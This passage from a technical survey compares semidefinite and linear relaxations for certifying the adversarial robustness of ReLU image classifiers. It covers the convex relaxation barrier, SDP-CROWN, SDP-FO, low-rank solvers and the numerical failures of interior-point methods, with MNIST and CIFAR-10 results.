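The toy network from the first section has the same two neurons but a different input box, and its margin is z₁ − z₂ + 2.4. The true minimum is 0.4, and the triangle program returns 0.15, at the input (1, −1). At that input x₂ is at the end of its range, so the vector **x**₂ cannot tilt, and the SDP limits z₂ to (2 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.12, while the triangle program allows 2.25. The SDP's minimum is about 0.27, at a nearby point.

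### A gap that grows with the network

The example extends to a whole layer. Raghunathan and colleagues consider d inputs in [−1, 1] and m hidden neurons, with each weight randomly set to +1 or −1, and maximise the sum of the activations. They prove that the triangle program's value is at least md/2. The SDP's value is at most a constant times m√d + d√m, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in m + d.

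The linear half takes one line. Each pre-activation ranges over [−d, d], so at x = 0 the triangle allows every activation to be d/2, and there are m of them. The semidefinite half follows from the circles, somewhat more directly than in the published proof, which works with matrix norms:

1. Each activation vector is a chord of a circle with the pre-activation vector as diameter, and a chord is never longer than the diameter. So ‖**z**ᵢ‖ ≤ ‖**a**ᵢ‖.
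2. The pre-activation vectors are weighted sums of the input vectors, so Σ‖**a**ᵢ‖² ≤ ‖W‖² Σ‖**x**ⱼ‖². Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. Each input vector has length at most 1, which makes the right-hand side at most ‖W‖²d.
3. The height of a vector is at most its length, and the sum of m numbers is at most √m times the square root of the sum of their squares. So Σzᵢ ≤ √m · ‖W‖ · √d.
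4. A random matrix of signs has a spectral norm of at most a constant times √m + √d, with high probability. Substituting this gives m√d + d√m.

When m = d, the ratio between the two bounds grows at least as fast as √d. The SDP bound exceeds the true maximum by at most a constant factor, because some inputs produce sums that grow at the same rate as the bound. A random input of +1s and −1s produces a sum of about 0.4m√d, and setting each input coordinate to the sign of the sum of its outgoing weights produces about 0.8d√m.

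The setting favours the SDP because no neuron is stable and every range is symmetric about zero, where the SDP has no disadvantage on single neurons. The theorem shows that the gap can be very large, but it doesn't predict the gap for trained networks, because their weights aren't random.

### The 2018 results on MNIST

Raghunathan and colleagues measured the gap on three networks trained to resist attacks, using the same 1,000 random MNIST test images for each and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Two of the networks, Grad-NN and LP-NN, have one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Grad-NN was trained with a penalty on an earlier bound based on the network's gradient, and LP-NN was trained using a linear relaxation. The third, PGD-NN, has three hidden layers and was trained on adversarial examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the most damaging direction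 and pulls it back within the allowed radius.

The table gives the percentage of images that each method failed to certify. The attack's success rate is a floor for every method.

| | Grad-NN | LP-NN | PGD-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack (floor) | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The linear program worked well only on LP-NN, the network trained for it, and the gradient bound worked at least moderately well only on Grad-NN, the network trained for that bound. The SDP gave useful certificates on all three networks, although none was trained for it, and it slightly improved on the linear program even on LP-NN. Stable neurons, which cannot switch between active and inactive, explain much of the linear program's results. On a typical input, only 20% of the hidden neurons in LP-NN can switch, compared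 with 75% in Grad-NN.

Images that the SDP failed to certify also tended to be close to the decision boundary. Their average margin after the attack was 1.2, compared with 4.5 for certified images, so a stronger attack might succeed on some of the uncertified images.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. For PGD-NN, both relaxations used pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic, which makes the comparison fair but weakens the linear program. Current linear verifiers compute much tighter bounds for hidden neurons and then split cases. The one-hidden-layer networks are a cleaner test because interval arithmetic is exact there, so 97% is the triangle relaxation's true failure rate on Grad-NN. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the linear program took about 5.

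### The convex relaxation barrier

A linear verifier might fail because it solves its relaxation poorly or because the relaxation itself is too loose. To separate these explanations, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* places the linear verifiers of the time in one framework, in which each method replaces z = ReLU(a) with convex limits on z in terms of a. The triangle is the tightest such replacement, so no method in the framework can give a tighter bound than the triangle program when both use the same pre-activation bounds.

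This limit also applies to some verifiers that never relax the ReLU explicitly. They start from the exact problem, attach a penalty to each violated equation of the network, and choose the penalties that give the best lower bound. The paper proves that, for ReLU networks, this Lagrangian dual has the same optimum as the triangle program.

Computing the best bounds that the framework permits took more than 22 CPU-years. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, these bounds were only slightly better than those of a fast existing method. The smallest successful perturbation that PGD found was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the linear methods could certify. Weak attacks may account for some of that gap, but better solvers for the same relaxation will not close it.

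The SDP is outside the framework because its constraints connect different neurons through the products in P. In the two-neuron example, the barrier is 3ε. No choice of lines for each ReLU gives a tighter bound, but the SDP gives 2.41ε.

Linear constraints can also pass the barrier if they use more information than the triangle does. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it bounds z using each of the neuron's inputs, not only their weighted sum. In the two-neuron example, two such bounds are z₁ ≤ ε + x₂ and z₂ ≤ ε − x₂. Both hold for every allowed input, and adding them gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2ε, the exact answer. A linear program with these two constraints is therefore tighter than the SDP here.

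Other verifiers use linear inequalities that involve several activations at once, which are tighter than single-neuron limits but take longer to compute. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) therefore generates them only for a few neurons, selected with the same rules that branch-and-bound uses to choose where to split. On fully connected MNIST networks, adding these inequalities let the verifier Marabou solve 49% more robustness queries in 17% less time. The barrier is thus a reason not to rely on the triangle alone, and semidefinite programming is one of several alternatives.

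### When is the semidefinite bound exact?

Zhang proves that the relaxation can be exact for one hidden layer, but for a modified problem. The usual question is how far an input x̂ must move before a wrong class overtakes the correct one. Zhang instead asks how far it must move before the activations come within a distance ρ of a chosen target ẑ:

minimise ‖x − x̂‖ subject to ‖ReLU(Wx) − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ.

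The distances are Euclidean. The SDP relaxation of this problem is exact if either of these conditions holds:

- ρ ≥ ‖ReLU(Wx̂) − ẑ‖
- ρ < ẑmin/(2(1 + κ)) and the largest entry of |Wx̂ − ẑ| is below ẑmin²/(2ρκ)

Here ẑmin is the smallest entry of the target, and κ depends only on the weights and is large when the rows of W are nearly dependent.

Both conditions describe easy problems. Under the first, the original input is already close enough to the target, so the answer is zero. Under the second, ρ is smaller than every entry of ẑ, so every neuron must be active at any acceptable input. The network is then linear over those inputs, and ordinary convex optimisation could solve the problem. The theorem shows that the SDP is tight in these cases, but it can be loose on other easy problems. With a single neuron and ẑ = 1, the acceptable inputs always form an interval, yet the relaxation is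 loose whenever x̂ ≤ 0 and ρ lies between 1/(1 + |x̂|) and 1.

The experiments suggest that exactness extends beyond what the theorem covers. Zhang solved 1,000 instances for each setting on MNIST and counted how often the solution had rank one. For a convolutional network, 100% of solutions had rank one with one layer and 0% with two or more. The second ReLU explains this difference. With one layer, the activation vector has to enter a ball around the target, and the shortest way in is along the vertical axis. A second ReLU turns that ball into a region bounded by a hyperbola, which a tilted vector may reach more easily.

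The ordinary certification problem corresponds to the limit of infinite ρ, where Zhang reports that the relaxation is generally loose. It is loose in the two-neuron example, which has one hidden layer and a bound of 2.41ε instead of 2ε. So the theorem is no reason to expect exact certificates in practice, even for shallow networks.

### Why the norm matters

All the examples so far use boxes. The case for semidefinite methods is stronger when the allowed perturbations form an ℓ2 ball, because a large change to one coordinate then leaves less room for changes to the others, and the lifted program keeps this coupling.

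Bound propagation handles the ball correctly in its last step, but it chooses the lines for each ReLU from that neuron's range alone. Those lines have to be valid throughout the surrounding box, whose corners are √n times as far from the center as the surface of the ball.

A simple example is to minimise −(ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(xₙ)) over the Euclidean unit ball, where the true minimum is −√n. Each input ranges over [−1, 1], so bound propagation uses ReLU(xᵢ) ≤ xᵢ/2 + ½. This replaces the objective with −n/2 − ½Σxᵢ, which has a minimum of −n/2 − √n/2 over the ball.

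But ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, and the absolute values of the coordinates of a point in the unit ball add up to at most √n. So a constant of −√n/2 is enough for all the neurons together, and the bound becomes exactly −√n. For n = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the true minimum is −28 and bound propagation returns −406.

### Putting a semidefinite offset into bound propagation

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, apply this correction throughout a network. They keep the slopes that bound propagation computes and replace the constant, or offset, with one derived from an SDP. For a ball with centre x̂ and radius ρ, the inequality

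c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + h

holds with

h = −½(λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ), where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0).

Here λ is the multiplier on the ball constraint in the dual of the SDP, so any positive value gives a valid offset. The SDP for one layer needs only a small matrix for each neuron, and the ball constraint links these matrices. Every other dual variable therefore has a closed-form solution, and the verifier never calls a semidefinite solver. It tunes λ and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. The multiplier λ adds only one parameter per layer, whereas a full SDP has about n² variables for a layer of n neurons.

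When the ball is centred at zero, the best λ gives the tightest possible offset for the chosen slopes. This offset is up to √n times smaller than the one from bound propagation, as in the example above. Chiu and colleagues have no such formula for other centres or deeper networks, and rely on experiments for those cases.

The SDP-CROWN experiments covered nine networks, with 200 images each. The largest network, ConvLarge for CIFAR-10, has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. At an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of the images in an average of 73 seconds. The verifier α-CROWN certified 2.5% in 47 seconds. Adding branch-and-bound and cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints found during the search, raised this only to 6%. An adversarial attack showed that at most 72.5% of the images could be certified.

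However, Chiu and colleagues had retrained all nine networks to have small Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change relative to the change in the input, and multiplying the spectral norms of the layers gives a crude estimate of it. That estimate alone certified 47.5% of the images on ConvLarge in about a second. The improvement over the best simple baseline was therefore 16 percentage points, far less than the improvement over α-CROWN.

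SDP-CROWN is also much looser than a full semidefinite relaxation. On a small fully connected MNIST network at radius 1.0, it certified 32.5% of images, taking 2.5 seconds per image. Bound propagation with branch-and-bound and cutting planes certified 41% in 173 seconds per image, and a full semidefinite relaxation certified 53% in about 18 minutes per image. The full relaxation was practical on only this one of the nine networks.

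### Keeping the shape of the ball through the layers

SDP-CROWN depends on small Lipschitz constants because of how it carries the ball from layer to layer. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted, and the method encloses that ellipsoid in another whose axes line up with the coordinates. If two neurons have nearly the same weights, for example, their pre-activations stay close together and the true region is a thin sliver along the diagonal, but the aligned ellipsoid around it is wide in every direction.

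The affine-image version that Chiu and colleagues published in 2026 fixes this. It keeps the aligned ellipsoid but also requires the pre-activations to equal Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. For an ℓ2 ball at the input, this describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. Any error from earlier layers carries over to later ones. The new version also tunes the slopes freely, whereas SDP-CROWN uses slopes from α-CROWN, which are suited to a box.

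The extra requirement adds a condition to the dual that a large dense matrix, with one row for each input of the layer, be positive semidefinite. Checking this exactly at every step would be as slow as solving a full SDP. Chiu and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition that is easier to check, which requires the diagonal entry in each row to be at least as large as a weighted sum of the absolute values of the other entries. Any matrix with this property is positive semidefinite, so the bound remains valid. The method also tunes the weights. In convolutional layers most of the entries are zero, which makes the sums fast to compute on a graphics processor.

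The table shows results for some of the 14 networks tested. Each cell lists the share of images certified and the average time. BICCOS is a linear verifier that uses branch-and-bound and cutting planes, and the last column is for the affine-image method with branch-and-bound added. Only the first two networks have small Lipschitz constants.

| Network, data and ℓ2 radius | Attack limit | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with splitting |
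|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST, 1.0 | 50.5% | 1.5% (1.4 s) | 40.5% (58 s) | 32.5% (1.9 s) | 44% (2.1 s) | 49.5% (8.4 s) |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% (11 s) | 6% (140 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 70.5% (14 s) |
| CNN-small NOR, MNIST, 0.15 | 98% | 3% (2.3 s) | 30.5% (112 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
| CNN-small ADV, MNIST, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% (2.5 s) | 3.5% (147 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) |
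| CNN-small NOR, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% (2.3 s) | 25% (104 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
| CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 13.5% (123 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |
| CNN-A-Adv4, CIFAR-10, 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 13.5% (116 s) | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) |

On the five ordinary networks, the affine-image bound without splitting certified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The original SDP-CROWN had done worse than linear branch-and-bound on CNN-A-Adv. The crude Lipschitz estimate certified nothing on all five networks, so special training cannot explain the gain. On the two CNN-A networks, the best version is still 11 to 14.5 points below the upper limit set by attacks.

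The 2025 results list the full semidefinite relaxation as certifying 53% of images on the MLP network, but the 2026 attack leaves at most 50.5% robust at the same radius. These figures conflict because no attack can succeed on an image with a valid certificate. Either the two evaluations used different images or one of the figures is wrong, so the 53% is weak evidence for how tight the full relaxation is.

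### Where ℓ∞ verification stands

For ℓ∞ balls, bound propagation with branch-and-bound is still the leading approach. The clearest evidence is the 2026 round of the annual verifier competition, in which α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It combines the tuned slopes of α-CROWN with branch-and-bound and cutting planes, and it uses mixed integer programming on smaller networks. None of the techniques its developers list is semidefinite.

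The competition compares whole tools, so it is only indirect evidence about relaxations. Fast attacks, support for many architectures and good use of a graphics processor all improve a tool's rank, and some benchmarks test properties other than robustness. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that every benchmark counts equally. Tools get no extra points for speed, but every problem has a time limit, which is a serious obstacle for a method that needs minutes for each bound.

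The two-neuron example shows why a tighter relaxation may not be worth the extra computation on a box. The SDP lowers the bound from 3ε to 2.41ε. But branch-and-bound needs only three cases: the first neuron inactive, the first active with the second inactive, and both active. Linear bounds give 2ε in each case, which is exact. This advantage fades on large networks and at large radii, where splitting needs many more cases.

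Chiu and colleagues also prove a version of the affine-image bound for boxes, but their main comparisons all use ℓ2 balls. It is still an open question whether the same construction can improve on linear verifiers for ℓ∞ perturbations.

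## What makes these programs expensive, and how has the cost been cut?

Solving the 2018 program of Raghunathan and colleagues took about 25 minutes per image, although their networks had fewer than 1,300 inputs and hidden neurons in total. The interior-point solver uses this time, and its work grows steeply with the size of P. Later methods either give the solver smaller matrices or avoid it.

### What an interior-point solver does

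An interior-point solver keeps all eigenvalues of P positive while it moves towards the minimum, usually in a few dozen steps. To stay away from the boundary, it adds the term −μ log det P to the objective. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so this term grows without limit as any eigenvalue approaches zero. Each step has four parts:

1. Replace the optimality conditions for the current μ with linear equations, as in Newton's method. The unknowns are the changes to P and to the multipliers on the constraints.
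2. Eliminate the changes to P. This leaves a system with one equation per constraint, which the solver then solves.
3. Move in the resulting direction, but stop before any eigenvalue of P reaches zero.
4. Reduce μ, which brings the next target closer to the true minimum.

Suppose P is an N × N matrix and the program has m constraints. Factorising P takes time proportional to N³. The system in part 2 has m² coefficients, and solving it takes time proportional to m³ if it is dense.

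Published growth rates for these programs differ because they are based on different values of m. Zhang and colleagues give N³ per iteration, which covers the work on the matrix. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues give N⁶ for time and N⁴ for memory in the worst case, where m is about as large as the number of entries in P. They estimate that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

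The 2018 program is far from that worst case. For its deepest network, N is 1,135 and m is about 2,100, so the system has about 4.6 million coefficients and fits easily in memory. With one equation for each of the 645,000 distinct entries of P, the system would have needed over three terabytes. At 10,000 activations and four constraints per activation, it would take about 13 gigabytes, so time would be the more serious obstacle. But many of the constraints that tighten the relaxation apply to pairs of neurons, and these push m towards N².

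Even a small network, with 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 200 neurons, needs a matrix of nearly a million entries. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, say this is close to the limit of what MOSEK, a leading commercial solver, can handle.

### One matrix for each pair of layers

Most entries of P appear in no constraint except the requirement that P be positive semidefinite. The ReLU constraints use only each activation, its square and its products with the previous layer's activations. The product of an activation in layer 1 with one in layer 3, for example, appears in neither the ReLU constraints nor the objective.

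*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) exploits this with a layerwise decomposition, which replaces P with one smaller matrix for each pair of consecutive layers. The matrix for layers k and k + 1 represents the pairwise products of the entries of (1, z⁽ᵏ⁾, z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾). Neighbouring matrices share a layer and must agree on all of that layer's activations, squares and pairwise products.

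With these matching overlaps, the smaller matrices give the same bound as the large one. Any feasible P contains the smaller matrices as blocks, and these blocks are positive semidefinite because P is. So the decomposed program's minimum cannot be higher than the original's.

The other direction uses the fact that the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix are the inner products of a list of vectors. Two neighbouring matrices give two lists, each with its own copy of the vectors for the shared layer. Because the matrices agree on the overlap, the two copies have the same lengths and angles, so the second list can be rotated or reflected to make the copies coincide. The two lists then merge into one, whose inner products fill in the missing entries. Repeating this along the network produces a feasible P with the same objective value.

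In general, this argument requires the pattern of entries to be chordal. The pattern is a graph with one point for each entry of v and an edge between two points if some smaller matrix contains their product. It is chordal if every cycle of four or more points has a shortcut, an edge between two points that are not neighbours on the cycle. A layered network meets this condition. The constant 1 is connected to every other point, so any such cycle through it has a shortcut. In any other cycle, a point from the latest layer has both its neighbours in that layer or the one before, so an edge connects them. A network whose layers also received input from much earlier layers would need larger matrices.

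For 784 inputs and hidden layers of 100 neurons, the sizes are:

| Hidden layers | Side of P | Sides of the smaller matrices | Distinct entries in P | Distinct entries after splitting | Equations for the overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 985 | 885 and 201 | 485,605 | 412,356 | 5,150 |
| 5 | 1,285 | 885 and four of 201 | 826,255 | 473,259 | 20,600 |
| 9 | 1,685 | 885 and eight of 201 | 1,420,455 | 554,463 | 41,200 |

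The first matrix hardly shrinks because it still contains all 784 inputs. If computing time grows with the cube of a matrix's side length, the time spent on matrix computations falls by a factor of only 1.4 for a network with two hidden layers, but by 6.3 for one with nine.

The overlap equations offset part of this gain. With nine hidden layers there are 41,200 of them, against about 5,000 constraints that describe the network. Batten and colleagues mention two ways to reduce their number. Merging several layers into a larger matrix leaves the bound unchanged. Matching only the activations of the shared layer takes 100 equations per overlap instead of 5,150, but the lengths and angles of the shared vectors can then differ between neighbouring matrices, so the bound may be looser.

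Even the looser version is at least as tight as the triangle program, because Batten and colleagues add the upper edge of the triangle for every neuron. They report that their method is an order of magnitude faster than the 2018 program. The decomposition accounts for only part of the speedup, since they also delete stable inactive neurons before solving.

### A bound from any set of multipliers

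Dathathri and colleagues avoid the interior-point solver by working on the dual problem. Their method, SDP-FO, uses gradient steps to search for good multipliers, and every set of multipliers it tries gives a valid bound. The derivation below reverses their sign convention so that the result is a lower bound on the margin.

Rescale every input and activation by its proven range so that it lies in [−1, 1], and let x be the vector of all n of them. Write each constraint of the quadratic model as qᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and choose a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for it. In a real run of the network no qᵢ(x) is positive, so

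margin ≥ margin + Σ λᵢqᵢ(x).

The right-hand side is quadratic in x. With v = (1, x), it equals c + ½vᵀMv, where the number c and the matrix M depend on the multipliers. If s is the smallest eigenvalue of M, then vᵀMv is at least s‖v‖². Every entry of v lies in [−1, 1], so ‖v‖² is at most n + 1. Together these give

margin ≥ c + ½(n + 1) · min(0, s).

In the S-procedure of Fazlyab and colleagues, multipliers give a valid bound only if the remaining quadratic expression is never negative. The eigenvalue term removes this condition by subtracting enough from the bound to cover any violation.

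For example, in the one-neuron network with margin 1.1 − z and z in [0, 1], substituting z = (1 + t)/2 with t in [−1, 1] gives a margin of 0.6 − ½t. If all multipliers are zero and v leaves out the input, M has zeros on its diagonal and −½ elsewhere. Its smallest eigenvalue is −½, so the bound is 0.6 − ½ = 0.1, which is exact.

Adding the input to v changes nothing about the margin, but n + 1 rises from 2 to 3 and the bound falls to −0.15. In a network with thousands of neurons, this penalty would be severe. Dathathri and colleagues therefore give each entry of v its own weight κᵢ ≥ 0. Since vᵢ² is at most 1, the bound becomes

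margin ≥ c − ½Σκᵢ + ½(n + 1) · min(0, smallest eigenvalue of M + diag(κ)),

where diag(κ) is the matrix with the weights on its diagonal. In the example, weights of ½ for the constant 1, 0 for the input and ½ for t raise the smallest eigenvalue to zero, and the bound is 0.1 again.

SDP-FO starts with all λᵢ at zero and the best κ for that choice, which amounts to interval arithmetic on the last layer. Gradient steps then improve the λᵢ and κ, and the method resets any negative value to zero. The best bound it can reach equals the optimum of the 2018 program if both use the same constraints and ranges.

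### Why the search needs little memory

Each gradient step requires the smallest eigenvalue of M + diag(κ) and its eigenvector. The Lanczos algorithm approximates both using only products of the matrix with a vector. Each product is a derivative of the quadratic expression above, and software for training neural networks can compute it with a few forward and backward passes through the network. SDP-FO therefore never stores P or M during the search, its memory use grows linearly with the number of activations, and it can run on a graphics processor.

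The Lanczos estimate is never below the true smallest eigenvalue, so a bound based on it could be too high. Dathathri and colleagues therefore compute the final bound with an exact eigenvalue decomposition. This took 5 minutes on one convolutional network, compared with about 0.1 seconds for a Lanczos estimate. The exact decomposition also needs the full matrix, so only the search runs in linear memory. For much larger networks, they suggest replacing the decomposition with error bounds on the Lanczos estimate that hold with high probability.

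### What SDP-FO certified

The table gives the share of 500 test images that each method certified under ℓ∞ perturbations. The attack limit is the share that survived PGD.

| Network | Data and radius | Attack limit | SDP-FO | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | MNIST, 0.1 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| CNN-A-Adv | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CNN-A-Mix | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
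| CNN-A-Mix-4 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.6% | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| CNN-B-Adv | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 20.4% |

MLP-Adv is the deepest network from the 2018 experiments. The CNN-A networks have about 10,000 activations and 200,000 parameters, and the CNN-B networks have about twice as many activations and ten times as many parameters. Networks labeled "Adv" were trained on adversarial examples, and those labeled "Mix" were trained on both adversarial examples and ordinary images. Networks with the suffix "-4" were trained with a larger radius, which made them easier to certify but less accurate on unaltered images.

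None of this training was designed to help a verifier. The most striking result is the improvement from 0.4% to 87.8% on MNIST, but it depends on the radius. On a CNN-A network trained and tested at radius 0.3, SDP-FO certified 43.4% of 100 images, while attacks set an upper limit of 80%. For the convolutional networks, the table compares SDP-FO only with a linear program, not with branch-and-bound.

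The method is still slow. On a P100 graphics processor, the longest runs took about 15 minutes for fully connected networks and three hours for convolutional ones. The CIFAR-10 runs used up to 150,000 gradient steps each.

Dathathri and colleagues also measured the search's error separately from the relaxation's. On ten MNIST problems that an interior-point solver could handle, the SDP-FO bound was on average 0.10 worse than the solver's. The solver's bound was 0.80 away from the worst margin an attack found. So the search comes close to the optimum on small networks, and most of the remaining gap comes from the relaxation or from attacks that miss the true minimum.

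Better pre-activation bounds close much of that gap. Computing them with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic raised the share of images certified on MLP-Adv from 83.0% to 91.2%. On the larger CNN-B networks, the certified share is still well below the upper limit set by attacks, and in preliminary experiments this gap grew with network size.

### A thin matrix in place of a large one

Chiu and Zhang keep the variables of the original program but store them more compactly, using a technique called Burer–Monteiro factorisation. Any positive semidefinite matrix can be written as P = YYᵀ, where the rows of Y are the vectors of the circle picture. If Y has only r columns, these vectors lie in an r-dimensional space. The matrix YYᵀ is positive semidefinite for any Y, so that condition no longer has to be imposed.

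When r = 1, all vectors lie on one axis and the problem is the exact quadratic model. It becomes the full semidefinite relaxation when r equals the number of rows in P. Adding a column can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the problem with a small r is at least as tight as the full relaxation. For the one-neuron program that returned −0.025, two columns are enough to reach that value, because the minimising matrix was the average of two rank-one matrices.

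When r is small, Y has far fewer entries than P. For 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, P has about 485,000 distinct entries, while a Y with 10 columns has 9,850. Chiu and Zhang found that 10 columns or fewer were enough on the networks they tested.

The drawback is that the problem in Y is not convex. A standard solver may stop at a local minimum whose value is above the true margin, and reporting that value would certify an unsafe input. Chiu and Zhang therefore never use the value itself as the bound. Local solvers also return multipliers on the constraints, and these give a bound much like the one in SDP-FO:

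margin ≥ z₀ + R² · min(0, smallest eigenvalue of S).

Here z₀ is the multiplier on the condition that the top-left entry of P is 1, S is the matrix of the quadratic expression left after subtracting the weighted constraints, and R² is an upper limit on the sum of P's diagonal entries. The bound is valid for any multipliers with the right signs, even if the solver stopped far from the optimum.

If S is positive semidefinite at a solution that satisfies the optimality conditions, the solution is a global minimum of the full semidefinite program. If S has a negative eigenvalue, the solver adds a column to Y and uses the corresponding eigenvector to improve the solution. It then continues from there and repeats the check.

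This guarantee requires the multipliers to be unique, which they are if the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality are linearly independent. People who apply the technique often assume this independence. Chiu and Zhang prove it for the verification problem, provided the solver does not get stuck at the corner of a ReLU.

The main result for the low-rank method is on an adversarially trained network with ℓ2 perturbations. The attack left 77.4% of the images correctly classified. The best verifiers based on the triangle relaxation certified 20.9%, and α,β-CROWN raised this to 67.2% before running out of time. The low-rank method, combined with bound propagation, certified 76.2% and took about as long as the best linear relaxation. An ℓ2 ball suits semidefinite methods, so this result is only weak evidence of how the method would perform on boxes.

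In *(DNN)²*, Zhang and colleagues apply a two-column factorisation to a tighter relaxation that also requires every entry of its lifted matrix to be nonnegative. These constraints make the multipliers non-unique, so the ones the solver returns may fail the check even at a global minimum. The method therefore searches the valid multipliers for a set that maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the check matrix. Across 100 ReLU networks, its bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. In their timing tests, the method's solve time grew linearly with network size, while an interior-point solver's grew cubically.

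### Why deeper networks cause solvers to fail

Besides being large, these programs may lack strict feasibility, which interior-point solvers rely on. A program is strictly feasible if some feasible P has all eigenvalues positive. If the program and its dual are both strictly feasible, their optimal values are equal, and the solver can stop when the gap between its current primal and dual values is close to zero. Without strict feasibility, the gap may never close, and rounding errors can lead to wrong answers.

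Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this condition weakens with depth in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels. For each problem, they computed how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible P can be, using 512-bit arithmetic to limit rounding errors. The table gives their MNIST results for 50 problems at each depth.

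| Layers | Problems solved | Average largest possible smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 98% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 98% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 98% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 18% | about zero |
| 12 | 2% | about zero |
| 16 | 0% | no reliable value |

Every two additional layers, up to eight layers, reduced the eigenvalue by a factor of 12 to 23. At ten layers, the eigenvalue was indistinguishable from zero.

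Ueda and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which concerns neurons that always output zero. If a neuron's upper bound is zero, the range constraint forces P[z²] to be zero, and a matrix with a zero on its diagonal cannot have all eigenvalues positive. They argue that preprocessing cannot solve the problem because some inactive neurons will always go undetected. But an undetected neuron has a positive upper bound in the program, so its diagonal entry can be positive unless the relaxation itself proves the neuron inactive. The explanation therefore covers fewer cases than they suggest.

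The second explanation is a theorem. The smallest eigenvalue of P is at most its smallest diagonal entry, which is at most (1 + T)(‖w‖² + b²) for any neuron with weights w and bias b, where T is a limit on the sum of squared activations in the previous layer. A single neuron with very small weights and bias can bring the program close to losing strict feasibility. However, the factor 1 + T is never below 1, so the theorem cannot explain an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁹ unless some neuron's weights and bias are all extremely small. The decline with depth is well documented on these small networks, but its cause is partly unclear.

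The evidence from published benchmark networks is weaker. Ueda and colleagues tested three two-layer networks and one nine-layer network, each with 100 neurons per layer, and concluded that strict feasibility had vanished in all four. But they solved only one problem per network, in ordinary precision. Two of the two-layer networks had values of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, higher than the average for the small two-layer networks that caused no trouble.

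### Remedies and their price

Ueda and colleagues tried five changes to the program:

- **ε-SDP** loosens each neuron's product constraint so that its two sides may differ by up to 0.01.
- **LeakySDP** enlarges the allowed region so that a neuron with a negative input may have a slightly negative output.
- **D-Scale** rescales the rows and columns of P by the neurons' upper bounds.
- **W-Scale** rescales the weights of each layer so that no neuron's weights are very small.
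- **B-Remove** deletes the range constraints on all hidden layers.

They tested these on full-size MNIST images, again with 20 neurons per layer, and counted a problem as solved if the gap between the primal and dual values fell below 10⁻⁶.

| Layers | 2018 program | Layerwise | ε-SDP | LeakySDP | D-Scale | W-Scale | B-Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 82% | 88% | 88% | 100% |
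| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 4% | 8% | 8% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

The existing programs failed on 41% of all problems, and B-Remove solved 88% of those. The layerwise program failed more often than the 2018 program at eight and ten layers, so smaller matrices do not help here. W-Scale directly addresses the small weights in the theorem but helped little, which is another sign that those weights are not the main cause of the failures.

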